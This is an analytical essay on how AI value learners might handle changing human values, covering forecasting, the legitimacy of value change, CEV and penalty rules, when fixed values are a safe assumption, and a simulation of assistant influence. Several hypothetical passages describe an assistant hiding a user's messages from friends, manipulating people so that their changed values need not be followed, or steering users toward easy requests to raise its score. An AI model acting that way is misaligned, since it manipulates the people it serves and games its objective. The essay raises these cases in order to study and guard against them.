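*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 young adults for a year and 203 for four months around their graduation. Participants underestimated how much their personality, values and quiz scores would change, and to a lesser extent how much they had already changed. They also expected more improvement than they achieved. Ellenberg's objection doesn't explain that last finding, because best guesses should be right about the average direction of change. Because some errors lean towards the person people hope to become, an assistant can't correct their forecasts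 with α alone. *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion* (Haas and Omura, 2021) found that culture affects the size of the illusion, so one correction is unlikely to suit everyone.

A value learner needs a probability for each set of values people might hold in the future, but it doesn't need to settle whether they are irrational about that future. A best guess doesn't include these probabilities. Someone who answers "5" should avoid a long lease if they mean "3 or 7", but could safely sign one if they mean "certainly 5". An assistant could ask people for these probabilities directly and check them against records of how others changed after similar events.

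### Forecasting a whole society

An AI system that serves many people over decades would need to forecast how their culture will change. Cultures develop through many interacting influences, and small events can change their course. In systems like this, forecasting errors can grow exponentially. If errors double every five years, making the starting information a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about 50 years, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand.

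Advanced AI would make future values harder to forecast, since its own decisions and discoveries would affect what people value. Predicting a discovery in detail would require already having made it. Forecasting what other AI systems will do would require simulating them faster than they run, and anyone who could do that accurately and with little compute would use the simulation instead of the original systems.

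The range of likely values may still be predictable, much as climate is easier to forecast than the weather on a particular day. In the formula, P(v at d | h) then spreads over more possibilities as the evaluation date *d* gets further away. The possibilities may also form separate clusters. Suppose a planner thinks a community is equally likely to end up with values A or values B, and can build in the country, in town or in a suburb. The suburb scores 6.5 under both sets of values, while the country and the town each average 6, so the suburb is the best choice today. Waiting until the community's values are clear and then choosing the best site would score an average of 9.

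Nobody has measured how fast errors in forecasts of human values grow, so the doubling time is only an illustration. Some changes are also fairly regular, such as those that follow the birth of a child. The argument is therefore a weak objection to forecasting one person's values ten years ahead, but a strong one to any rule that depends on what a whole society will value a century from now.

### Replacement, development and refinement

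A forecast also has to include the right possibilities. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, distinguishes three ways in which values change:

- In value replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one. Anna used to eat meat, but she changes her mind about the moral importance of animals and becomes a vegetarian.
- In value development, a person adds a value without giving one up. Bob still values courage and comes to value compassion too.
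- In value refinement, a person makes an existing value more detailed. Clara used to think that honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people in other ways.

A move from values A to values B is a replacement, and the transition model already represents it. Development and refinement may lead to values that the designers never listed. Ammann argues that this must happen regularly, because people meet situations they have never considered and have to form an attitude to them. Modern contraception changed attitudes to sex, marriage and women's roles, and artificial wombs could change attitudes to parenthood. A forecast that covers only A and B gives all other values a probability of zero. Designers could set aside some probability for unlisted values, but the assistant couldn't score a house by values it can't describe.

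Ammann counts a change as genuine only if it affects how the person reasons and acts, and only if it could have gone differently. A change that could not have gone differently might be the unfolding of a value the person already held in latent form. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might come to support a strong state that keeps the peace by force. Since either could happen, Ammann concludes that the child's adult values are not already fixed. Under Wentworth and Lorell's compression test, by contrast, ageing counts as real change even if it is inevitable.

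Whether a child's adult values are latent or open affects whose values count. If they are latent, a value learner could treat them as the child's own from the start and try to discover them. If they are open, the people who raise or teach the child help decide what those values will be, and an AI tutor would be one of their tools.

### What makes a change legitimate

None of the three kinds of change is always acceptable. A cult, for example, can refine a recruit's idea of honesty until it requires honesty only toward fellow members. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, argues that AI systems should not cause illegitimate value changes or prevent legitimate ones.

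The case for such a distinction is that people can object to how a change happened without objecting to the result. Suppose two people come to love the countryside. One suspects they have been missing something and spends several weekends walking there with a friend. The other has an assistant that hides messages from friends in town until the only company left is on country walks. Both end up with the same values, so what is wrong in the second case must be the process.

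The first person's change resembles what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. Ammann describes aspiration as a rational way to develop values, in which someone pursues a good they only partly grasp, such as fine cooking before they have learned to enjoy it. This suggests judging a change by how far the person directed it and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Both are matters of degree. Viewers of a video feed that gradually fills with country life aren't forced to watch, but they didn't ask for the change either, and the feed may exploit habits that are hard to break.

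Harm is another warning sign. Large changes in values have often required frightening, deceiving or addicting people, and designers could refuse to count changes produced in these ways. But a very persuasive AI might produce large changes without harming people in these ways.

A person's approval of a change afterwards is much less reliable, because the change may have caused it. The table compares possible tests by applying them to four people who come to prefer a quiet life.

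| How the change happened | Approves beforehand | Approves afterwards | Chose it and could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries country weekends out of curiosity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An assistant hides messages from friends | No | Yes | No |
| Has a child and comes to want quiet evenings | Perhaps | Yes | Chose it, but can't stop |
| Asks an assistant for help to enjoy solitude, then loses all interest in other people | Yes, to the original aim | Yes | Yes, but no longer wants to |

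Everyone in the table approves of their change afterwards, so later approval can't separate the cases. Requiring approval beforehand rules out the hidden messages, but it would also rule out many improvements. For example, a bigot may be horrified by the idea of becoming tolerant. The process test handles the first two cases well, but if applied strictly, it rejects parenthood, which few people regard as an illegitimate influence.

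The last case is the hardest for the process test. The person started freely and could have stopped at any time, but the change removed their reason to stop. An assistant could guard against this by agreeing on limits with the person at the start, and by occasionally pausing its influence to see whether the new preference lasts. These checks would catch a change that depends on constant encouragement, but not one that had become permanent before the first pause.

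After judging a change, designers must decide how the judgement enters the formula. Suppose they give each path to new values a weight from 0 (no authority) to 1 (full authority). By year 5 of the house example, the probability of values A has fallen from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.23, which leaves 0.77 for values B. Suppose half of that 0.77 comes from cases in which somebody manipulated a person who had values A, and these cases get a weight of 0. If the assistant drops the manipulated cases and rescales the rest, A's share rises to 0.37 and the town is still better. If it scores those cases by the values the person had before the manipulation, A's share is 0.61 and the country is better.

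Using the earlier values is easier to defend, because people still deserve to be served after someone manipulates them. But it can reward an assistant for making a change illegitimate when it would otherwise have to follow that change. If a person with values A is slowly coming to want company, the assistant could manipulate them into wanting it now. The change would then be illegitimate, and the assistant could keep scoring the country by values A. To prevent this, designers would have to estimate what the person would have come to value without the manipulation.

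### Proposed rules for choosing the values

Writers on alignment have suggested several general rules that would remove the need to judge every change separately. Each rule uses different values in the score for year *t*.

| Rule | What scores year *t* |
|---|---|
| Better information | The values the person would have if they knew the relevant facts |
| Extrapolated volition | The values people would agree on after repeated idealisation |
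| No AI influence | The values people would have in year *t* without AI |
| Time average | The average score under the values of the last *k* years |
| Distance penalty | The values of year *t*, minus λ × D(θₜ, θ₀) |

In the last row, D measures how far the person's values θₜ have moved from their starting values θ₀, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Correcting for missing information works well for mistakes of fact. Someone who wants the country house because they believe it has a railway station nearby would presumably want to be corrected. It is less clear how to make the correction when the relevant knowledge comes from experience. Designers could ask what people would think of an outcome after trying it. That would help someone who wrongly expects to hate town life, but it would also count in favour of heroin if addicts wanted more of it. The designers would need the judgement of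 someone who has had the experience without being changed by it, and for heroin or parenthood there may be no such person.

Coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, goes much further. An AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up together for longer. It would repeat the process and act on the wishes that converge. In the formula, an idealised future replaces the evaluation date *d*.

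Whether the process converges depends on whether idealisation narrows or widens disagreements. Suppose one person gives quiet a weight of 0.6 and another gives it 0.4. If each round of reflection halves the gap between them, it falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and then 0.05, and their views converge. If each round makes both more confident in their own view and widens the gap by half, it grows to 0.3 and then 0.45. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay that proposes an alternative, doubts that anyone can currently tell whether the process has a limit, or whether it has only one. The requirement that people grow up together for longer also calls for a long-range forecast of cultural change, which is the weakest kind of forecast.

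A rule that uses the values people would have without AI has the same form as natural shifts scoring, and it removes the reward for persuasion. But over long periods the comparison becomes hard to define. A world that had banned AI would probably be more cautious than this one, so its people's values would differ for reasons unrelated to manipulation. They would also have no settled views on technologies that only AI makes possible. And changes without AI aren't always legitimate, since governments and employers have long shaped people's values for their own purposes.

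Averaging over time protects people from sudden shifts but makes the system slow to respond. Suppose a person switches permanently from values A to values B in year 2, and the assistant averages over the last five years. A still has a weight of four fifths that year and three fifths the next, so the assistant favours A until year 4. Averaging also delays the effect of manipulation, but an assistant that can keep up its persuasion for five years will have replaced the whole average.

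Slowing change doesn't limit how far it eventually goes. If a society's values take a random step of size 1 each year, they will typically be about 10 from where they started after a century. If the steps are half that size, the values will take four centuries to get that far. A pull of 10% a year back towards the starting point would keep the typical distance at about 2.3 for as long as the pull lasted. This is an argument for penalising distance from earlier values instead of the speed of change.

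The penalty can also encourage an AI to stop people from changing. In an earlier example, persuading someone with values B to adopt values A gained 2 points a year after an unpleasant first year. If the distance between A and B is 1, a penalty of λ = 3 for each year of changed values removes that gain. But if someone starts with values A and would naturally move to B, keeping them at A already gains 2 points a year, because the country scores 10 under A and the town 8 under B, and the penalty raises that gain to 5. Designers could avoid this by giving distant values less weight in the scoring instead of penalising change, but a strong enough version would amount to initial scoring.

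Someone also has to choose whose values to start from. Using the values of the people alive when the system is built would give one generation a lasting veto over its descendants, the problem that led Hibbard to update the agent's goal. An average over everyone who has ever lived would be less self-centred, but about 93% of those people are dead, and most of the dead lived before modern science.

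### Evolution as an anchor

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes a reference point that is not tied to any particular generation. It defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that evolution has given people, including moral intuitions such as a sense of fairness. These intuitions rank some outcomes clearly but leave many others unranked. Most people would agree, for example, that human extinction is terrible. A value learner would consider only utility functions consistent with the clear rankings.

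This would rule out some disasters while leaving cultures free to develop. It helps little with ordinary value change, because people have evolved preferences for both quiet and company, so it would permit either house. A commenter also objects that evolution favours loyalty to one's own tribe, whereas the AI in the essay is meant to serve everyone. Some evolved preferences, such as a love of sugar, now harm the people who have them. For these cases the essay returns to something like extrapolated volition, though perhaps extrapolating only a limited distance.

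Evolution might be more useful for judging changes to human biology. If people could edit their genes or add brain implants, they could alter their values far more than upbringing does. Designers could count new values only if people who had them could still survive as hunter-gatherers. That would exclude values engineered to be trivial to satisfy.

The test would give odd results in other cases. Suppose psychopathy is largely genetic, and that a small number of psychopaths can always prosper among trusting people. If a society edited out the relevant genes, the trait would return under natural conditions, so the change would fail the test. Even after the last psychopath had died, an AI that followed the test would have to keep giving weight to what psychopaths would have wanted. Few people would accept that, which suggests that whether a value would survive under natural conditions is a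 poor guide to whether it has authority.

### Could deeper values stay fixed?

All these rules assume that values really change. On an opposing view, only superficial values do. People may change their minds about how to organise society, but they are guided by deeper values about how such opinions should develop. If so, a value learner could find the deeper values and keep them fixed, and it would not need to choose an evaluation date.

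Ammann discusses a version of this view. Someone who likes chocolates wants a yellow box because they think it contains some, and loses interest when they learn it is empty. They still like chocolates as much as before. Similarly, Garry's new love of poetry might only mean that he has found another way to get pleasure, which he valued all along.

Ammann accepts that some values are much more stable than others, but denies that a fixed value must lie behind every change. We can always invent one. Wanting a box of chocolates can be explained by a love of chocolates, that by a love of tasty food, and that by a desire for pleasure. This kind of explanation fits whatever happens, so it doesn't predict whether Garry will take up poetry or jazz. It also leaves out what Garry's friend Harriet finds marvellous about poetry, which might lead him to try it.

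This is a good reply to the claim about pleasure. Values about value change are more specific, and we can use them to make predictions. Someone who thinks that only arguments should change their mind will distrust a preference they picked up from friends. But these values change too. After caring for a dying parent, the same person might come to believe that experience can teach them things that arguments can't. They would then accept changes they used to reject, and a system that had fixed their earlier standard would still reject those changes.

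The opposing view is more convincing about the machine than about people. Whatever rule designers choose for weighting changes in values, the value learner applies it as a fixed standard for judging whole histories, as Dewey's formula does. If designers let people revise the rule, they need another standard for deciding which revisions count. They can make the fixed part small, for example by specifying only who may change the rule and under what conditions, but they can't remove it.

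## When fixed values are a safe assumption, and why change is left for later

A value learner that allows for change needs a transition model, an evaluation date and some way to judge which changes count. An assistant that orders this week's groceries doesn't need these, because the person's tastes will hardly change before the food arrives, but one that chooses where someone will live for ten years does. For cases in between, designers have to decide whether they can safely treat values as fixed.

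### Writers who set value change aside

In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, Wei Dai, who raised the objection mentioned earlier that different experiences would give a person different values, asked whether later essays in the series would deal with it. Rohin Shah, who wrote the essay, replied that they wouldn't, and gave no reason. Shah added that if Dai was right, the problem would defeat any framework in which an AI maximises expected utility, not just value learning.

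*Value Learning*, an online reference page, explains Dewey's proposal and links to more than a hundred related essays. It mentions value change in one sentence, as a potential challenge.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the assumption that preferences are static, but consider it reasonable for systems that deal with users over fairly short periods, in interactions that designers can separate from their wider social context. They add that researchers can always avoid the harder problem, since many transformative uses of AI don't require an assistant that helps one person with everything. Kanwal and Tran, who want alignment research to focus on how preferences develop, make a similar concession about systems whose influence is limited and brief.

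These examples reflect different views. Shah left the question open, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would avoid it by building narrower systems. There are at least four possible reasons to postpone the problem, and some are much better than others.

### How good the reasons are

Fixed values are already hard to infer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even a learner that prefers simple explanations can't rule out that people systematically choose what they like least. Someone who picks a country house might love quiet, or might hate it and be choosing as badly as possible. If behaviour can't settle this for one unchanging utility function, it seems sensible to solve the simpler problem of fixed values first.

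Leaving value change for later only makes sense if the solution for fixed values would still work once values change. Dai's objection applies even to a learner with unlimited data, because simulating more lives would only produce more versions of the person, and nothing would show which version's values are right. So value change may determine whether there is anything definite to learn, and a theory that leaves it out might not be repairable later.

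Dai suggested a two-stage repair. The AI would first learn how the person currently wants their life to go while they work out the rest of their values. They might want a safe place to think and talk to others, with help from the AI but no strong pressure from it. The AI would then learn the full utility function only from lives that fit this description. Shah pointed out that this assumes people can be wrong about everything except how they want their lives to go. They might say they want freedom from manipulation when they would have done better to let the AI argue with them about what they care about. Dai agreed that the assumption was false, and wanted people to have that freedom only because there was no safe way to let an AI argue with them like this. Shah thought the result might still be close enough to lead to a great future.

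It is also unclear how much experience changes a person's values. Shah read Dai's objection as covering even considered life goals, since hearing one convincing moral argument and not another could lead someone to different goals. Another participant hoped that, without outside pressure, the order in which people hear arguments would rarely make something very important to them unimportant. That would make Dai's problem much smaller, but nobody in the discussion had evidence either way.

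Allowing for change also adds quantities that the data may not determine. With k possible sets of values, a learner that assumes fixed values has k − 1 starting probabilities to estimate, since they must add up to 1. A basic transition model adds k × (k − 1) probabilities of moving from one set to another. The total rises from 1 to 3 for two sets of values, and from 9 to 99 for ten. If the transition probabilities also depend on which of five kinds of action the AI takes, the total for ten sets is 459.

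But leaving these numbers out sets every chance of change to zero, which is also a guess. In the house example, ignoring the 20% yearly chance of a switch from values A (mainly quiet) to values B (mainly company) leads the assistant to choose the country for ten years, which loses 22.5 points compared with the town under real-time scoring. The opposite mistake, assuming a 20% chance for someone whose values never change, loses 24 points. To avoid both mistakes, the assistant only needs to know whether the yearly chance is above or below about 8%, where the better choice switches.

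A third reason for waiting is that choosing an evaluation date is largely an ethical question rather than a technical one. Carroll and colleagues suggest that there may be no definitive notion of optimal behaviour when preferences change. Kanwal and Tran add that the problem has no single answer until designers decide which changes count as improvements. Engineers might reasonably want philosophers or the public to make that decision.

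However, the choice of date can't be postponed in a working system, because its calculation already uses some date. In the house example, assuming fixed values gives the same totals as initial scoring. Training on human feedback is closer to final scoring. Learning from demonstrations favours people's early preferences, as Kanwal and Tran note. Keswani and colleagues list further options, including averaging the earlier and later preferences or using neither. Engineers can let others choose the date by making it an explicit setting, but they can't leave it out of the model.

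The best reason to assume fixed values is that many tasks are too short for values to change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give grocery shopping, trip planning and mathematics homework as examples of tasks in which people readily weigh considerations against each other. A system that does one such task and stops has little need for a model of how values change. How short the task must be depends on the decision.

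### How long the shortcut works for the house

Suppose the person can sign a lease of any length but can't leave early. As before, P(A) starts at 0.7 and falls by a fifth each year. The assistant that assumes fixed values always chooses the country, because it expects 7.6 points a year there and 5.2 in town. Real-time scoring gives these totals:

| Length of lease | Country | Town | Better choice |
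|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.6 | 5.2 | Country |
| 2 years | 14.1 | 11.0 | Country |
| 3 years | 19.7 | 17.2 | Country |
| 4 years | 24.5 | 23.7 | Country |
| 5 years | 28.8 | 30.6 | Town |
| 10 years | 45.0 | 67.5 | Town |

The shortcut gives the right answer for leases of up to four years and the wrong one for leases of five years or more. The town becomes the better place to live in the third year, but its advantage takes until the fifth year to outweigh the country's lead from the first two.

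The shortcut works for longer when values change more slowly. It works for up to seven years if the yearly chance of change is 10%, 15 years if it is 5%, and 36 years if it is 2%. In each case, the yearly chance multiplied by the number of years is between 0.7 and 0.8. A designer who knew the rate only roughly could use this as a rule of thumb for similar decisions.

The limit also depends on how clear the original choice was. If the assistant had started with a probability of 0.95 for values A, the shortcut would work for leases of up to seven years at the 20% rate. If it had started at 0.55, the shortcut would fail on a two-year lease, though the mistake would lose only 0.12 points. So when two options are nearly tied, a small change in values can reverse the choice, but choosing wrongly matters little at first.

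These limits apply to how long the person has to live with a decision, which may be much longer than the task itself. An assistant can fill in a ten-year lease in a few minutes. Designers who judge by the length of the conversation would wrongly treat this as a short task, for which fixed values are a safe assumption.

Designers also can't assume that people's answers stay the same over short periods, as the kidney experiment showed. Keswani and colleagues add that the stakes differ between tasks. A recommender that misses a change in someone's taste in films suggests films they don't enjoy, whereas a hospital system that misses a change in an allocation policy may give a kidney to the wrong patient.

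### Influence and revision

The calculation for the lease assumes that the chance of change is the same in both houses. If the assistant's choice affects that chance, the usual rate of change doesn't show how long the shortcut of assuming fixed values will work. In an earlier example, a lonely year in the country changed a person's values from A to B, while life in town did not change them. With the scores from that example, the two houses are equal over four years and the town is better over five or more. An assistant that assumes fixed values would never have a reason to choose the town, and a survey of how often people's values change in town would not have revealed the problem.

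One advantage of assuming fixed values is that an assistant can't plan to change values its model treats as constant. It may still influence people by accident, or because training rewarded it for doing so. It would then mistake the results for better evidence about what they had wanted all along. Nor can we expect an assistant to avoid influence completely. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people's stated preferences depended on whether they had to choose between options, rate them or price them, and argue that even asking about a preference helps to form it. In practice, we can only require that the system's influence be small compared with the differences that decide the choice.

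Assuming fixed values is much safer if people can revise the decision. Suppose the lease runs for one year at a time and the assistant asks about the person's values before each renewal. This plan scored 86.2 earlier. The person moves 0.6 times on average, so even if each move subtracted 10 points, the plan would still score about 80, well above the 67.5 for staying in town. The assistant can choose each year as though the latest answer will always hold, so it doesn't need to forecast how the person's values will change.

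The assistant still has to let new answers replace old ones. If it gave old evidence full weight, like the fixed-values assistant in the holiday example, it could keep renewing the lease in the country even though it could choose again every year. A sensible compromise is to treat values as fixed when planning until the next review, but not when interpreting evidence from several years ago.

A long series of short tasks can also break the conditions that each task meets separately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a general-purpose assistant whose reward R(s, c) depends on the situation s and the current context c, such as the user's request. If it tries to maximise the total over everything it does, its utility is

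U = Σₜ R(sₜ, cₜ)

This assistant can raise its score by steering people into contexts where it is easy to score well, for example by persuading them to make simpler requests. The formula has the same structure as real-time scoring, with requests in place of the person's values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building assistants that compare two courses of events only if the same contexts occur at the same times in both. Such an assistant would try to do each task well but would have no preference about which tasks it received. They say nobody yet knows how to build one at scale.

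### The case against waiting

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant that helps someone over a long period needs more than the fixed-values model. People adapt to what is available to them, learn, reflect, drift, and sometimes deliberately change what they value, for example by practising an art until they appreciate it. Designers can handle some of this by serving the preferences people would have if they were better informed. But when someone's informed preferences change through drift or a new way of life, the later ones are no more rational than the earlier ones. Averaging over the person's past, present and future selves would require deciding how much weight to give each, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it overlooks the practical unity that makes someone one person.

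They would therefore have an assistant follow the standards of a good assistant instead of targeting preferences, much as people expect a doctor to follow the standards of medicine. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what someone values, help them make an informed choice when the options are hard to compare, and leave the decision to them. It would also let their values develop in acceptable ways without manipulating or restricting them. In the house example, it might mention that many people in the same position come to want company, point out the risk of a ten-year lease, and let the person choose.

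This works well when the assistant can ask someone to decide. It gives less guidance when the assistant has to act alone, or when the person's answer depends on how it presents the options. The word "acceptable" also brings back the question of which value changes are legitimate. Standards for assistants change too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate these standards, but a system trained on one year's agreement could be out of date the next year.

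Kanwal and Tran still consider people's preferences but make their development the main object of alignment. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments such as a person's identity, and abstract values. These layers help explain why no single time limit suits every system. Hunger can change a want within hours, while an abstract value such as security may last for decades. A designer could reasonably treat one layer as fixed and let another change.

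Their model also separates what the AI does from how designers have arranged the interaction. A news app, for example, may influence people through its alerts as much as through the stories it selects. Besides the influence budget and other constraints described earlier, Kanwal and Tran limit conflict between the layers:

Σₜ γᵗ × D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

Here D measures how strongly the layers of the person's preferences θₜ disagree about what to do in situation sₜ. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, can give later conflict less weight, and ε is the most conflict that designers will accept. Kanwal and Tran give the example of someone who works longer hours to support their family until the work undermines family life. An assistant that only helped this person earn more would make the conflict worse.

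Another requirement is that the AI keep more of a person's options open when it is less certain about their preferences. In the house example, this would favour a one-year lease over a ten-year one without requiring an accurate forecast. The shorter lease makes the decision easier to revise, and easy revision is also what makes it safe to assume fixed values.

Kanwal and Tran don't test their framework. They leave open how to measure each layer, how to compare the layers and how much conflict to allow, so two teams could follow the framework and build very different systems. Their most useful proposal for deciding when to wait is that the requirements should grow with a system's influence and persistence, not its intelligence. A system that stays with someone for years and adapts to them would need stronger guarantees than one that answers a single question.

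### Assistants in a changing society

Small effects on individuals could also add up across a population. Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind explore this with a mathematical model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. Each simulated user has a personal assistant and a set of values V, written as a list of numbers. The assistant keeps its own estimate M of those values. A third list, E, represents the values that would serve the user best under current social conditions, and it changes over time. At each step, the assistant's estimate and the user's values change as follows:

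M(t+1) = M(t) + λ × (V(t) − M(t))

V(t+1) = V(t) + w × (E(t) − V(t)) + α × (M(t) − V(t)) + s × (N(t) − V(t)) + noise

The AI learning rate λ sets how quickly the assistant's estimate follows the user. The human learning rate w sets how quickly the user adapts to social conditions. N is the average of the values held by the user's neighbours in a social network, and s is the strength of their influence. The assistant's influence, α, measures how strongly it pulls the user towards its estimate of them. Tomašev and colleagues call this "alignment strength", though they acknowledge that the usage may not be standard.

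By default, the simulation has 1,000 users with 60 numbers each, 40 for values relevant to everyone and 20 for values specific to a community. The assistant's influence and learning rate are both 0.1, while human learning and social influence are both 0.05. Social conditions drift by 0.002 per step.

If conditions drift steadily in one direction at speed v, the user ends up following them at a constant distance. Leaving out noise and social influence, Tomašev and colleagues derive these lags:

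- The user lags behind conditions by v × (α + λ) / (λ × w).
- The assistant's estimate lags behind conditions by v × (α + λ + w) / (λ × w).
- The assistant's estimate lags behind the user by v / λ.

With the default numbers, the assistant's estimate has to move 0.002 a step to keep up with the user. It closes a tenth of its distance from the user each step, so it settles 0.02 behind them. The assistant then pulls the user back by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 a step. To offset this pull and still move forward by 0.002, the user must learn at a rate of 0.004 a step. Users close a twentieth of their distance from social conditions each step, so they settle 0.08 behind those conditions. Without the assistant's influence, they would settle 0.04 behind.

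The next table shows results from the same equations in other settings. The last column shows how many steps a user needs to get halfway to new conditions after a sudden change, again without noise or social influence.

| AI influence α | AI learning rate λ | User's steady lag | Steps to get halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0.04 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 27 |

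Strong influence does the most damage when the assistant's estimate is out of date. Raising the AI learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 removes most of the extra delay, even with influence at 0.5. Users may not notice that the estimate is old, because they compare the assistant with themselves. At the default settings, the assistant is only 0.02 behind users, who are 0.08 behind social conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which people keep relying on an assistant that agrees with them while both fall behind.

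Their simulations of sudden change follow the same pattern. In one set, they moved the best values for everyone by 0.8 units and counted the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took much longer with stronger influence, and it slowed sharply when influence was above 0.25 and the AI learning rate was below 0.1. In a more extreme test, they moved conditions by 1.5 units at step 30 of a 150-step run. Users with influence of 0.1 were badly adapted at first but recovered quickly, while those with influence of 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily.

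Tomašev and colleagues interpret these results as a form of value lock-in, but in most of the model it only delays users' adjustment. They prove that the effects of any single shock eventually die away if all the rates are above zero. According to the equations, 120 steps after a shock, users with influence of 0.5 would still have about 37% of the distance left to cover, compared with 6% for those with influence of 0.1. A longer run would show more recovery. Lock-in is permanent only if the assistant never updates its estimate, which is the fixed-values assumption in its strictest form. With λ at zero and influence at 0.1, a user would settle only a third of the way from their old values to the new conditions.

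The delay could also slow society. In an extension of the model, social conditions, such as institutions, respond to what people value. If that response has a strength of 0.05, conditions change at half the speed they would if only outside forces, such as technology, drove them. This fraction falls to a third when AI influence is 0.1 and to a seventh when it is 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation, because people who adapt slowly also slow the institutions they are adapting to.

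How worrying this is depends on the model's assumptions. At the default settings, the larger lag lowers the utility of the user's own values only from 0.997 to 0.987, where 1 is the maximum. The model also gives influence no benefits. The assistant carries out tasks according to its estimate of the user regardless of α, so influence can only hold people back. The proof that less influence is always better under steady drift follows largely from this assumption.

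The assistant in the basic model can only pull people towards values they used to hold, because its estimate is an average of their past values. The danger in real-time scoring is that an assistant could persuade people to adopt values that are easier to satisfy, but this assistant can't do that. Another extension adds a fixed set of values chosen by the developer, which permanently draws users towards those values instead of just making them lag behind. This pull could bring two communities with opposite ideals closer together even if their members never met.

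The most important assumption is that people's values should move towards E. A society might drift towards abolishing human rights protections, and under the model anyone who resisted would count as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that attachment to past values may protect people from some catastrophic changes. Their results therefore support faster updating only when people should follow the change.

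The same problem affects their proposed remedy, in which the assistant reduces its influence when the user's values are far from E and restores it once the user has caught up. In simulations, this works best if the assistant also updates its estimate faster during the change. Otherwise its old estimate pulls the user back when its influence returns. But a real assistant can't observe E. Tomašev and colleagues suggest approximating it with other signals, and whoever chooses those signals would be deciding which changes in people's values the assistant should help along.
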